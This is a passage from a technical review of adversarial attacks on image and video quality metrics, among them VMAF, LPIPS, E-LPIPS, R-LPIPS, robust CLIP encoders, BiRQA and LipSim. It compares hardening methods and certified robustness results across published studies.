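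Video compression has the clearest practical example. VMAF, developed by Netflix with the University of Southern California, is a learned metric that combines several hand-designed measures using a model trained on human ratings, rather than comparing neural network features. libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, has an option that tunes video for VMAF. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) reports the published result that, with this tuning, processing the video before compression cut the amount of data by 37.91% at the same VMAF score, while adjusting the compression alone cut it by 4.69%.

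Their own experiments show that such a gain may mean little to viewers. They searched for ordinary adjustments of contrast, sharpness and brightness that would raise VMAF on 618 videos. The most effective, a local contrast adjustment, raised the score by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. In a test with 114 people and six videos, the adjustments raised VMAF by 46% on average, but people chose the original in 58.3% of comparisons with an adjusted version.

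People ranked one adjustment, a form of tone mapping, above the original. Rewarding it may be reasonable when VMAF is used to judge which video looks better, but not when it is used to judge how faithfully an encoder preserved the original. Netflix later released VMAF NEG, which aims to exclude gains from enhancement, and recommends it for comparing encoders. Sharpening combined with a brightness adjustment still raised VMAF NEG by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%.

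Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained a small network to alter images before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score better. They trained separate versions for LPIPS, DISTS and two hand-designed metrics, HaarPSI and VIF. The network applies the same 32,707 weights to every image rather than searching for a new perturbation each time. At a low JPEG quality setting of 10, it improved LPIPS scores by 18.94% on average. In a separate test at a setting of 5, with a differentiable approximation of JPEG, the LPIPS score improved on 97.8% of 1,500 images.

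They then asked 531 people to choose between images compressed with and without this processing. The table shows how often the metric scored the processed image as better and how often people chose it.

| Metric the network was trained on | Metric chose the processed image | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |

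LPIPS scored the processed image as better nine times in ten, but people preferred the unprocessed image about two times in three. The paper also reports preference scores fitted to the same votes, and these favour the processed images by about two to one for every metric. That contradicts the preference for unprocessed images, so the labels on the scores may be swapped. People also saw only a few selected pairs, so these proportions may not hold for other images.

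A second metric can reveal this kind of tuning if it works differently from the target metric. PSNR, which measures pixel error, and SSIM were the best at detecting it, because their scores generally fell when the processing raised the target metric. DISTS did not reveal the tuning in the network trained on LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. Reporting LPIPS and DISTS together may therefore add little protection.

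Siniukov and colleagues were looking for a weakness, so their result shows what a developer could gain from tuning to LPIPS, not that any contest entrant has done so. It also does not show that every improvement in LPIPS is meaningless. When Ding and colleagues tested metrics on the outputs of their 44 networks, LPIPS reached 2AFC scores of 78.8% for deblurring and 83.4% for compression, compared with 51.8% and 68.9% for PSNR. Some of those networks had first been trained to reproduce the original's pixels and then tuned on LPIPS itself.

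## Hardened metrics tested by experiment

Learned metrics fail under attack, and sometimes as training losses, because some small changes to an image move the network's features a great deal while some large changes barely move them. Three methods aim to reduce this unevenness. E-LPIPS averages the score over random changes to the images. R-LPIPS retrains the channel weights of LPIPS on attacked images. The third method retrains the whole network on such images to produce a robust encoder. The measured benefit depends so much on the attack that the same metric can look fairly robust in one test and not robust at all in another.

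### How E-LPIPS works

Kettunen and colleagues apply the same random transformation T to both images, compute LPIPS, and average the result over many draws of T:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb E_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

Each draw combines five changes:

1. Shrink both images by a whole-number factor from 1 to 8. Small factors are the most likely, and about 65% of draws leave the size unchanged.
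2. Shift the images by up to seven pixels in each direction.
3. Flip them left to right, flip them top to bottom and swap their axes, each with a probability of one half.
4. Put the three colour channels in a random order.
5. Multiply each colour channel by a random number between 0.2 and 1.

This gives about 627,000 combinations, not counting the brightness factors, which can take any value in their range. If a perturbation is tuned to one exact alignment between the image and the network's filters, almost every draw will therefore have a different alignment.

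Kettunen and colleagues also changed the VGG network. Their distance uses every convolutional layer and the colours of the image itself, while plain LPIPS uses only the last layer at each resolution. They replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of features, with average pooling. Under max pooling, an attacker can change the smaller values in a block without affecting the output, as long as they stay below the largest. They also added dropout, which switches off a random 1% of the features in each draw.

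The channel weights of E-LPIPS were fitted to human judgements without the transformations, which were used only in testing. E-LPIPS scored 69.16% on BAPPS, between plain LPIPS with VGG (68.65%) and with SqueezeNet (70.07%), so averaging over the transformations did not reduce agreement with people on ordinary distortions.

One draw of E-LPIPS takes about 10% longer than plain LPIPS, and Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 draws for a precise distance, or roughly 330 times the computation. A training loss needs only one draw per step, because the randomness averages out over many steps. For a 2AFC question, they recommend using the same draws for all the images, so that most of the random variation cancels when the two distances are compared.

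### What each change contributes

To find out which changes to the metric matter, Kettunen and colleagues repeated their missed-change attack on 30 images, adding the changes one group at a time. The table shows the ℓ2 distance the attack moved the image, divided by the ℓ2 distance to the slightly noisy copy that sets the attack's limit.

| Version of the metric | Distance reached |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
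| All layers and average pooling added | 14.5 |
| Shifts, flips and axis swaps added | 10.8 |
| Colour changes added | 6.3 |
| Several scales added | 4.6 |
| Dropout added (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

Colour changes gave the largest relative reduction, at 42%. Dropout cut the remaining distance by 35%, although it removes only 1% of features. These percentages depend on the order in which the modifications were added, because a later one has fewer weaknesses left to fix.

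The false-alarm attack also got much weaker. The attacked copies reached 0.63 times the mean distance between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times for LPIPS with VGG. At that distance, a copy detector with a strict threshold would probably still miss a copy that looks similar to the original.

Both attacks measure the change to the image in ℓ2 distance, which favours metrics that behave like ℓ2. If the metric were ℓ2 itself, the missed-change attack could move the image only as far as the noisy copy, for a perfect score of 1. Part of E-LPIPS's gain could come from including the image's colours in the distance. That part is probably small, since adding all the layers, colours included, and using average pooling together reduced the figure only from 16.3 to 14.5. E-LPIPS also agrees with people on BAPPS far more often than ℓ2 does (63.2%), so it is not just a pixel distance.

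### Why averaging might work for a metric

An attacker who knows about the random transformations can average over them too, using an attack called Expectation over Transformations (EoT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws one or more transformations, computes the gradient through each and follows the mean gradient. EoT had already defeated image classifiers that relied on random transformations. Kettunen and colleagues used it in their attacks, so the figures above apply to an attacker who knows the defence.

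Averaging may seem to help metrics more than classifiers partly because an attack on a metric has to change every hidden feature, as Kettunen and colleagues suggest, and partly because researchers judge success differently. For example, an attacker might be able to move a classifier's score by 16 when a shift of 1 is enough to change its answer. If averaging cuts the 16 to 3, the attack still succeeds every time and the defence looks worthless. The same reduction in a metric's response counts as a fivefold improvement because Kettunen and colleagues measured distances rather than wrong answers.

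A metric's answer to a 2AFC question also has a threshold, so the fivefold improvement may not prevent flips, which Kettunen and colleagues did not test. The images that Ghildyal and Liu built against plain LPIPS flipped 21% to 33% of E-LPIPS's correct answers, even though the attack never used E-LPIPS's gradients.

The strength of the original attack is also uncertain. With only one draw per step, which Kettunen and colleagues find generally sufficient for optimisation, each gradient is noisy. Averaging 300 draws per step would cut the noise by a factor of about 17 and might make the attack stronger. In the R-LPIPS paper, Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that E-LPIPS is robust because averaging defences have failed for classifiers, but they did not attack it. The 2025 comparison by Croce and colleagues does not include it either.

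### Adversarial training in R-LPIPS

R-LPIPS keeps the LPIPS formula with AlexNet and changes how its weights are fitted. Let x be the reference image, x₀ and x₁ the two distorted versions, and h the recorded human preference between them. A small network g turns the two distances into a predicted preference, and the cross-entropy loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from h. Ghazanfari and colleagues solve

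$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\Big(g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\Big)$$

At each training step, an attacker looks for the perturbation δ of x₀ that makes the prediction worst. The attacker tries to increase x₀'s distance from the reference if people preferred x₀, and to reduce it if they preferred x₁. The optimiser then adjusts the channel weights w and the parameters θ of the small network to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

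Ghazanfari and colleagues leave AlexNet's own weights unchanged, although they describe the result as a metric with adversarially trained features. A given perturbation therefore moves the features as far as it did before, and training can only reduce the weight the metric gives to the channels that move most. If those channels also carry information that people rely on, training can make the metric harder to attack only by making it less accurate.

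The table gives 2AFC scores on the six parts of BAPPS, with and without a PGD attack on x₀ at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. R-LPIPS here is the version trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Distortion | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur and others) | 74.6 | 70.9 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| Neural networks (CNN) | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| Enlarging | 71.4 | 71.8 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
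| Deblurring | 60.9 | 60.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| Colourising | 65.5 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Frame interpolation | 63.0 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Average | 69.8 | 69.2 | 59.9 | 62.4 |

The gain under attack averages 2.4 points. It is largest on the CNN distortions, at 5.2 points, and slightly negative on colourising. Perturbing x₁ or both images gives average gains of 3.0 and 3.8 points. Training against ℓ2 attacks instead gave a smaller average gain of 1.4 points under the ℓ∞ attack on x₀. The gains are small and were measured under an attack that was probably weak, though Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the increase in robustness as consistent.

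### Two harder tests

Croce and colleagues tested R-LPIPS with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, half that used in the original paper. Its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 7.0% on BAPPS and from 71.6% to 16.2% on NIGHTS, far below the 62.4% average in the original paper. Four differences between the tests could explain the gap.

Ghazanfari and colleagues used the usual BAPPS score, which gives partial credit when voters disagree, while Croce and colleagues gave each question a single correct answer. Given how often people agree on BAPPS, always choosing the less popular image would earn a partial-credit score of 15% to 26%, but 0% under single-answer scoring. If R-LPIPS is right on 7% of questions, and those questions have a typical split of votes, its partial-credit score would be about 20% to 29%. The difference in scoring therefore accounts for about 13 to 22 points of the 55-point gap.

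Croce and colleagues ran 100 steps of APGD, always pushing the metric towards the wrong answer. If Ghazanfari and colleagues raised the distance of x₀ in every question, as their scores suggest, their attack would have pushed the metric towards the right answer whenever people preferred x₁.

Croce and colleagues perturbed the reference image, which changes its distance to both candidates at once. If those distances are 0.30 and 0.40, an attacker who perturbs the closer candidate has to raise its distance by 0.10 to close the gap, while an attacker who perturbs the reference could raise the smaller distance by 0.05 and lower the larger by 0.05. Croce and colleagues describe the version of R-LPIPS they used as trained on attacked reference images, but the R-LPIPS paper describes attacks on x₀, a distorted image. If the R-LPIPS paper is right, they tested the metric on a type of attack that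 was not used in its training.

Croce and colleagues enlarged the BAPPS patches from 64 by 64 to 224 by 224 pixels and perturbed the enlarged versions. The enlargement gives the attacker 12 times as many values to change and may also explain some of the difference in scores without an attack.

The published figures don't isolate the effects of the last three differences. NIGHTS avoids the scoring problem because its voters were unanimous, yet R-LPIPS retained only 16.2% accuracy on it, far below the 50% expected from random choices.

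Results in *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) support the view that the original PGD attack by Ghazanfari and colleagues was weak. On BAPPS, with the same 8/255 bound, a one-step FGSM attack lowered the accuracy of LPIPS from 74.2% to 26.0%, whereas the PGD attack had left roughly 60%. Accuracy fell to 13.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and to 10.2% under C&W (Carlini and Wagner), an optimisation-based attack. *BiRQA*'s own version of LPIPS with plain adversarial training, also labelled R-LPIPS, kept 29.8% under AutoAttack and 30.6% under C&W. Adversarial training therefore helped by 16 to 20 points but left the metric worse than random guessing.

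### Training the encoder itself

Croce and colleagues retrained only CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, using two earlier hardening methods, TeCoA and FARE. Neither method uses human similarity judgements. Their metric is the cosine distance between the retrained encoder's embeddings.

TeCoA uses ImageNet labels. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embeddings ψ(t₁), …, ψ(t_K) of captions such as "A photo of" followed by each class name. Write f_k(x) for the cosine similarity between the image and caption k. For an image with the correct class y, the loss is

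$$\mathcal L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

The loss falls when the attacked image stays closer to its own caption than to other captions. It has no term that preserves features that aren't needed to distinguish ImageNet classes.

FARE uses no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and asks the new encoder to place every attacked image where the original placed the unaltered one:

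$$\mathcal L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

If this loss is at most τ² for an image, the new embedding of the unaltered image is within τ of its original embedding, since δ can be zero. The new embedding of every attacked copy is also within τ of that original embedding, so no perturbation inside the bound can move the new embedding by more than 2τ. A low loss therefore both limits false alarms and preserves the original features. Training only lowers the average loss on ImageNet images under one attack, so the method aims for these properties but does not guarantee them on new images.

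Croce and colleagues trained three of the CLIP encoders for two passes over ImageNet with ε at 4/255, and used hardened versions of a larger fourth encoder from earlier work. DINO has no text encoder, so they could harden it only with FARE. They tested all the metrics with APGD on the reference image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks bounded by 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2. "Tuned" means further training on NIGHTS with LoRA, on unattacked images.

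| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ | NIGHTS, ℓ2 | BAPPS | BAPPS, ℓ∞ | BAPPS, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 71.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DINO, FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| DINO, FARE, tuned | 95.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
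| CLIP, FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP, FARE, tuned | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 | 20.1 |
| CLIP, TeCoA, tuned | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 | 20.0 |

R-LPIPS and the hardened CLIP encoders both use adversarial training, but only the CLIP training changes the features. This probably explains a large part of the difference between 16.2% and 81.9% on NIGHTS, although the networks and training data also differ.

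### Better accuracy without an attack

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and these encoders did become less accurate at classifying objects. The TeCoA version of CLIP with ConvNeXt fell from 71.8% to 67.1% on ImageNet, and from 71.6% to 56.2% on average across 13 other classification datasets. But the same training raised its accuracy on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 92.3%. Across the four CLIP encoders, hardening with FARE or TeCoA raised NIGHTS accuracy by 3.4 to 7.4 points, while DINO gained only 0.7.

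Croce and colleagues suggest that training against invisible changes suppresses features that mean nothing to people and keeps those that follow shape and content. This would help with similarity judgements, because features that respond to invisible patterns add noise to every distance. They did not test this explanation directly and leave the cause to future work.

The advantage of the hardened versions depends on the task. After LoRA tuning on NIGHTS, they have no advantage with ConvNeXt, scoring 95.0% and 95.3% against 95.4% for ordinary CLIP. On THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three images, ordinary CLIP scores 50.7%, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%. Tuning on NIGHTS generally lowers scores on THINGS, which suggests that it fits the metric to one kind of similarity.

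Surprisingly, tuning on ordinary images made the hardened encoders in the table more robust. The FARE version of CLIP rose from 74.3% to 85.6% under the ℓ∞ attack. Croce and colleagues speculate that tuning lets the metric rely on a few task-relevant features that earlier training had already made robust. Tuning may also help because it follows the DreamSim procedure, which widens the gap an attacker has to close. The same tuning left ordinary CLIP at 0.0% under attack, so a wider gap helps only when perturbations can't move the features far.

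### How far the robustness goes

Weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so Croce and colleagues ran further attacks on the FARE version of CLIP. Raising the number of APGD steps from 50 to 1,000 left ℓ∞ accuracy at 74.3% and lowered ℓ2 accuracy only from 66.7% to 65.6%. They then ran Square Attack, which uses scores but not gradients, with 5,000 queries per image. It caused no errors on questions that had withstood APGD. If the encoder had resisted APGD only because its gradients were uninformative, Square Attack would probably have done better.

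The hardened CLIP's accuracy eventually falls to zero for both norms as the perturbation bound increases. This is a sign that the attack works, since a large enough perturbation can turn the reference into a different picture. It also means the figures in the table apply only near the bounds tested.

The 30.2% on BAPPS is the highest ℓ∞ figure for any metric in the comparison, but it is still well below random guessing. This encoder's accuracy under attack varies greatly across the six parts of the dataset. It was 48.2% on the neural-network distortions and 49.5% on the traditional ones, but only 12.5% on deblurring and 10.7% on frame interpolation. Without an attack, its accuracy on those last two is 65.0% and 67.2%. People often disagree about such images, so the two candidates' distances are probably nearly tied and easy to flip. The encoders that scored 87.2% on NIGHTS, where voters were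 unanimous, and 30.2% on BAPPS are therefore similarly stable, but the BAPPS questions are much harder.

All the attacks in this comparison limit the change with a pixel norm. Croce and colleagues trained with ℓ∞ perturbations and used ℓ2 attacks to represent types of attack that the encoder had not seen. The two limits allow different changes. Moving every value in a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 bound of 3, but the ℓ2 bound lets an attacker change a few pixels much more. Neither permits a slight warp or a recolouring that leaves the picture looking the same. In classifiers, ℓ∞ training left only 0.5% of images correct under all five attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues combined, which is a discouraging precedent. Testing whether robust CLIP fails in the same way as a metric would require attacks such as stAdv and ReColorAdv.

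The table also covers only flips, and a metric that rarely reverses its ranking can still give a small distance to two images that look very different. An attack like the missed-change search on E-LPIPS would test for this. Croce and colleagues rebuilt recognisable pictures from robust CLIP's embeddings, which is encouraging, but they did not search for the most different-looking image with a similar embedding.

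### Hardened quality metrics from 2025 and 2026

Image quality metrics predict the rating that people would give a damaged image. Adversarial training is awkward for them because a perturbed photograph has no rating of its own. A picture of a cat can keep the label "cat" when noise is added, but the noise may slightly lower its quality. An earlier method uses another metric to correct the rating of each attacked image. Gushchin and colleagues point out that an attack may fool that metric too, and that the correction must be redone for every dataset with a different rating scale.

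Their alternative, anchored adversarial training, leaves eight images in each batch of 16 unaltered as anchors, and the attacker perturbs the other eight. Each perturbed image has a human rating slightly above that of one anchor and slightly below that of another. The loss penalises the metric only if its score for the perturbed image falls outside the range between those two anchors' scores. If the anchors score 4.1 and 5.9, a perturbed image that scores 6.4 is 0.5 above the range.

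Gushchin and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. Suppose that the metric scores each anchor within ε of its human rating, that the nearest anchors on either side have ratings within η of the perturbed image's rating, and that no score overshoots its anchors by more than Rδ, where R is the range of ratings in the batch. Then every score in the batch is within

$$E\le\varepsilon+\eta+R\,\delta$$

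of the human rating. In their example, on a scale from 0 to 10, the three terms are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, for a maximum error of 0.45. To derive the formula, start at the human rating, move up by at most η to the next anchor's rating, by at most ε to its score, and by at most Rδ to the score of the perturbed image. The same steps work downwards.

This limit applies only to the images in one batch and the perturbations that the training attack found, so it does not cover new images or stronger attacks. The training loss also averages the four largest violations, while the theorem requires a limit on the single largest, which can be up to four times that average.

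The new metric, BiRQA, feeds four hand-designed comparisons of the two images, including an SSIM map and a colour difference map, into a small network, each at four scales. Gushchin and colleagues trained it and LPIPS in several ways, always against a ten-step PGD attack bounded at 8/255, and tested the metrics with different attacks at the same bound. The table shows results under AutoAttack. Its KADID-10k columns give the rank correlation between the metric's scores and human ratings on that dataset, which has 10,125 distorted images.

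| Metric and training | KADID-10k | KADID-10k, attacked | BAPPS accuracy | BAPPS accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, no defence | 0.893 | 0.239 | 74.2% | 13.5% |
| LPIPS, plain adversarial training | 0.858 | 0.266 | 72.8% | 29.8% |
| LPIPS, corrected ratings | 0.852 | 0.481 | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| LPIPS, anchored | 0.860 | 0.532 | 73.6% | 45.9% |
| BiRQA, no defence | 0.954 | 0.350 | 79.4% | 37.6% |
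| BiRQA, anchored | 0.941 | 0.597 | 78.2% | 58.0% |

Plain adversarial training raised the correlation of LPIPS under attack only from 0.239 to 0.266, while anchored adversarial training more than doubled it. Anchored BiRQA did best, and its correlation on unaltered images fell by only 0.013. Its 58.0% on BAPPS is above random guessing but not directly comparable with the 30.2% for robust CLIP, because Gushchin and colleagues define their attack as a perturbation of the distorted image, not the reference. The training datasets and image sizes also differ.

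Two details suggest that stronger attacks could lower these figures. AutoAttack combines several attacks and should be hard to beat, but on BAPPS the single C&W attack did more damage to both versions of BiRQA in the table. Neither attack, then, found the worst perturbation for every question. All the perturbations also stayed within the 8/255 bound, so the results don't cover warping or recolouring.

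In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) tried to harden metrics without adversarial training. Their metrics rate a single image with no original for comparison. They inserted an orthogonal convolution, a layer that preserves the length of any difference between two inputs. A perturbation of length 2 still has length 2 after this layer, whereas an ordinary layer might stretch it to 20. They then pruned redundant channels and briefly retrained the network.

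The table shows some of their results for one quality model, Linearity. It compares the new layer with adversarial training and with a training penalty on large gradients. The rise is the average amount by which an attack increased the predicted quality score.

| Version | Correlation with human ratings | Rise under attack | Testing time, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.0 |
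| Adversarial training | 0.855 | −0.209 | 1.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.265 | 1.0 |
| New layer before the first block | 0.766 | 0.415 | 1.2 |
| New layer before the sixth block | 0.923 | 0.289 | 2.8 |

Placed late in the network, the new layer cuts the attack's rise in score by 29% and barely lowers accuracy. Placed at the start, it lowers accuracy badly and gives no protection. Adversarial training stops the attack completely, and attacked images even score lower than the originals, but it reduces the correlation by 0.07. Meleshin and colleagues describe their method's computing overhead as minimal, although its best version takes nearly three times as long to run.

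The modest gain is consistent with the mathematics. A single length-preserving layer doesn't stretch a perturbation, but the ordinary layers before and after it still can. Limiting the change in the final score requires a known limit on how much every layer between the image and the output can stretch a difference.

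## Metrics with proved stability

In LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked their own metric on the NIGHTS dataset with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03. Its accuracy was 75.3% under PGD but 15.2% under APGD, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by 60 percentage points.

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a given size can change a metric's answer to a particular question. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts such proofs with adversarial training, which gives no formal guarantee. The certified score at a given size is the share of questions that the metric answers correctly and with a proof covering that size. The true worst-case accuracy lies between this score and the accuracy measured under an actual attack.

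### An encoder that never stretches differences

LipSim's certificate relies on a 1-Lipschitz encoder, a network f whose outputs are never further apart than its inputs:

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2\le\|x-y\|_2$$

The stretching limits of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a difference could together stretch it by a factor of up to 1,024, but layers that each have a limit of 1 have a combined limit of 1, however many there are. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite limit, and that a classifier with a known limit can certify an answer in one run. DreamSim's vision transformers depend on attention, so LipSim replaces them with a new network of 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers.

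Each layer subtracts a correction from its input:

$$\phi(x)=x-2W D^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)$$

W and b are learned, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of the absolute values of WᵀW. If x is a single number and W a single weight w, then D is w². The layer's slope is then 1 where the ReLU outputs zero and 1 − 2w²/w² = −1 elsewhere, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs.

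The proof also requires every feature vector to have length 1. LipSim first adds the same learned vector to every output, which can make the outputs longer but leaves the differences between them unchanged. It then shortens any vector longer than 1 to length 1, which never increases a difference. Dividing every vector by its length would stretch differences between short vectors, tenfold for vectors of length 0.1. If a vector is still shorter than 1 after the addition, the guarantee fails and the metric gives no answer. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that this never happened on NIGHTS.

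Strictly, the vectors of the perturbed images must also have length at least 1. A perturbation of size ε shortens the vector by at most ε, so a length of at least 1 + ε for the unaltered image would be enough. The paper reports only that the lengths are at least 1.

### From the encoder to the metric

LipSim uses DreamSim's cosine distance. For vectors of length 1, this is d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y). If an attacker adds δ to x, the distance to y changes by

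$$|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)|=|(f(x+\delta)-f(x))\cdot f(y)|\le\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second is the 1-Lipschitz condition. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 can therefore change any LipSim distance by at most 0.1.

The bound is tighter for an image and its altered copy. The cosine distance between two vectors of length 1 is half their squared Euclidean distance, so d(x, x + δ) is at most ½‖δ‖². LipSim's distance therefore cannot exceed 0.5 for a perturbation of length 1.0. An attack with perturbations of that length moved DreamSim's distance to about 0.6, while most of LipSim's distances stayed close to zero.

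The same argument certifies a 2AFC choice. Let r be the reference, a the candidate that the metric prefers and b the other one. The margin is

$$M=d(r,b)-d(r,a)=f(r)\cdot\big(f(a)-f(b)\big)$$

Perturbing r by δ lowers M by at most ‖δ‖ times the distance between f(a) and f(b). The choice cannot flip while ‖δ‖ is below

$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}$$

Suppose f(r) = (1, 0), f(a) = (0.8, 0.6) and f(b) = (0, 1). The distances of a and b from the reference are 0.2 and 1, so the margin is 0.8. The candidates' features differ by (0.8, −0.4), which has length 0.894. The certified radius is therefore 0.8/0.894, or about 0.89.

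An earlier general rule for Lipschitz classifiers would give a radius of M/2, or 0.4. LipSim's radius is never smaller, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The improvement is largest when the candidates' features are close together.

### Why the radius cannot exceed 1

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds M by ‖f(r)‖ ‖f(a) − f(b)‖. Since ‖f(r)‖ is 1, the radius R is at most 1, regardless of the image or the amount of training.

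An ℓ2 radius of 1 is small. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level has an ℓ2 length of √150,528/255, or about 1.52, so this radius allows a one-level change to at most 65,025 values, 43% of the total.

The attacked reference also has features of length 1, so they must move along the unit sphere to reach a tie. In the example, this requires a movement of 1.05 instead of 0.89. Accounting for this raises the largest possible radius slightly, to √2 (about 1.41), which is still smaller than a change of one grey level everywhere.

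Typical radii are much smaller than 1. If the reference has the same features as the closer candidate, R is half the distance between the two candidates' features. When those features are 30 degrees apart, R is 0.26. The three images in a NIGHTS question come from the same prompt, so their features are probably often close.

### Training and scores

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim in two steps. In the first, called distillation, they trained the network to reproduce DreamSim's feature vectors on ImageNet photographs. The network received an ordinary version of each photograph and one with altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, while DreamSim received only the ordinary version. Matching both versions to the same target discourages the network from relying too much on colour.

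They then tuned the network on NIGHTS with DreamSim's loss, but required a gap of up to 0.5 between the two distances, compared with DreamSim's 0.05. The table gives the percentage of NIGHTS questions that each of three versions answers correctly, and the percentage certified at three ℓ2 perturbation sizes.

| Gap required in training | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
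|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

A wider gap lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points and doubles the certified score at the largest perturbation size. The sizes are ℓ2 lengths, although they are written as fractions of 255 like the ℓ∞ bounds in other experiments. A length of 108/255 allows a change of 1/255 to 11,664 values, about 8% of the image, and a length of 36/255 allows the same change to 1,296 values.

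The paper states that the version distilled from DreamSim has the best certified scores, but a version distilled from OpenCLIP reaches 25.4% at 108/255. On BAPPS, which LipSim was not tuned on, the three versions in the table have certified scores of 30.0% to 31.7% at the smallest perturbation size and 5.3% to 7.0% at the largest.

Actual attacks do far less damage than the certificates allow for. Under APGD, the version with the 0.2 gap kept 82.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, 79.8% at 1.0, 72.2% at 2.0 and 61.8% at 3.0. Part of the difference may come from a weakness of the attack. Another part comes from the proof, which assumes the encoder passes on every perturbation at full size, although most probably move the features much less.

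The constraint also makes the metric less accurate on unaltered images. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Ghazanfari and colleagues classified each test image by its ten nearest neighbours in feature space. Accuracy was 85.3% with LipSim's features and 99.0% with DreamSim's.

### An independent test

Croce and colleagues attacked three versions of LipSim on NIGHTS in their 2025 comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

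| Version | No attack | ℓ∞ = 4/255 | ℓ2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled only | 86.6 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| Tuned, gap 0.2 | 88.5 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| Tuned, gap 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |

The most robust version of LipSim scores 32.8% under the ℓ∞ attack, twice as much as R-LPIPS but far less than the adversarially trained CLIP encoders, which have no certificate. The distilled network is already 1-Lipschitz but scores only 8.6%. An encoder can satisfy the 1-Lipschitz limit and still put the two candidates at almost the same distance from the reference. Most of LipSim's practical robustness on this test therefore comes from the wide gap between those distances that it learned on NIGHTS.

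For the version with the 0.2 gap, accuracy at an ℓ2 bound of 3 is 15 points lower than in the original paper. Accuracy without an attack is 3 points higher, so the two teams may not have tested exactly the same model or prepared the images in the same way. Neither result conflicts with the certificates, since both attack bounds allow perturbations much larger than 1. A better attack may lower the scores under attack again, but it can't lower the certified scores if the assumptions hold.

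### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture, because it combines an existing model's results on many noisy copies of an image. Sun and colleagues combine hash-match results by majority vote, but a metric outputs a number, so it needs a different rule for combining results.

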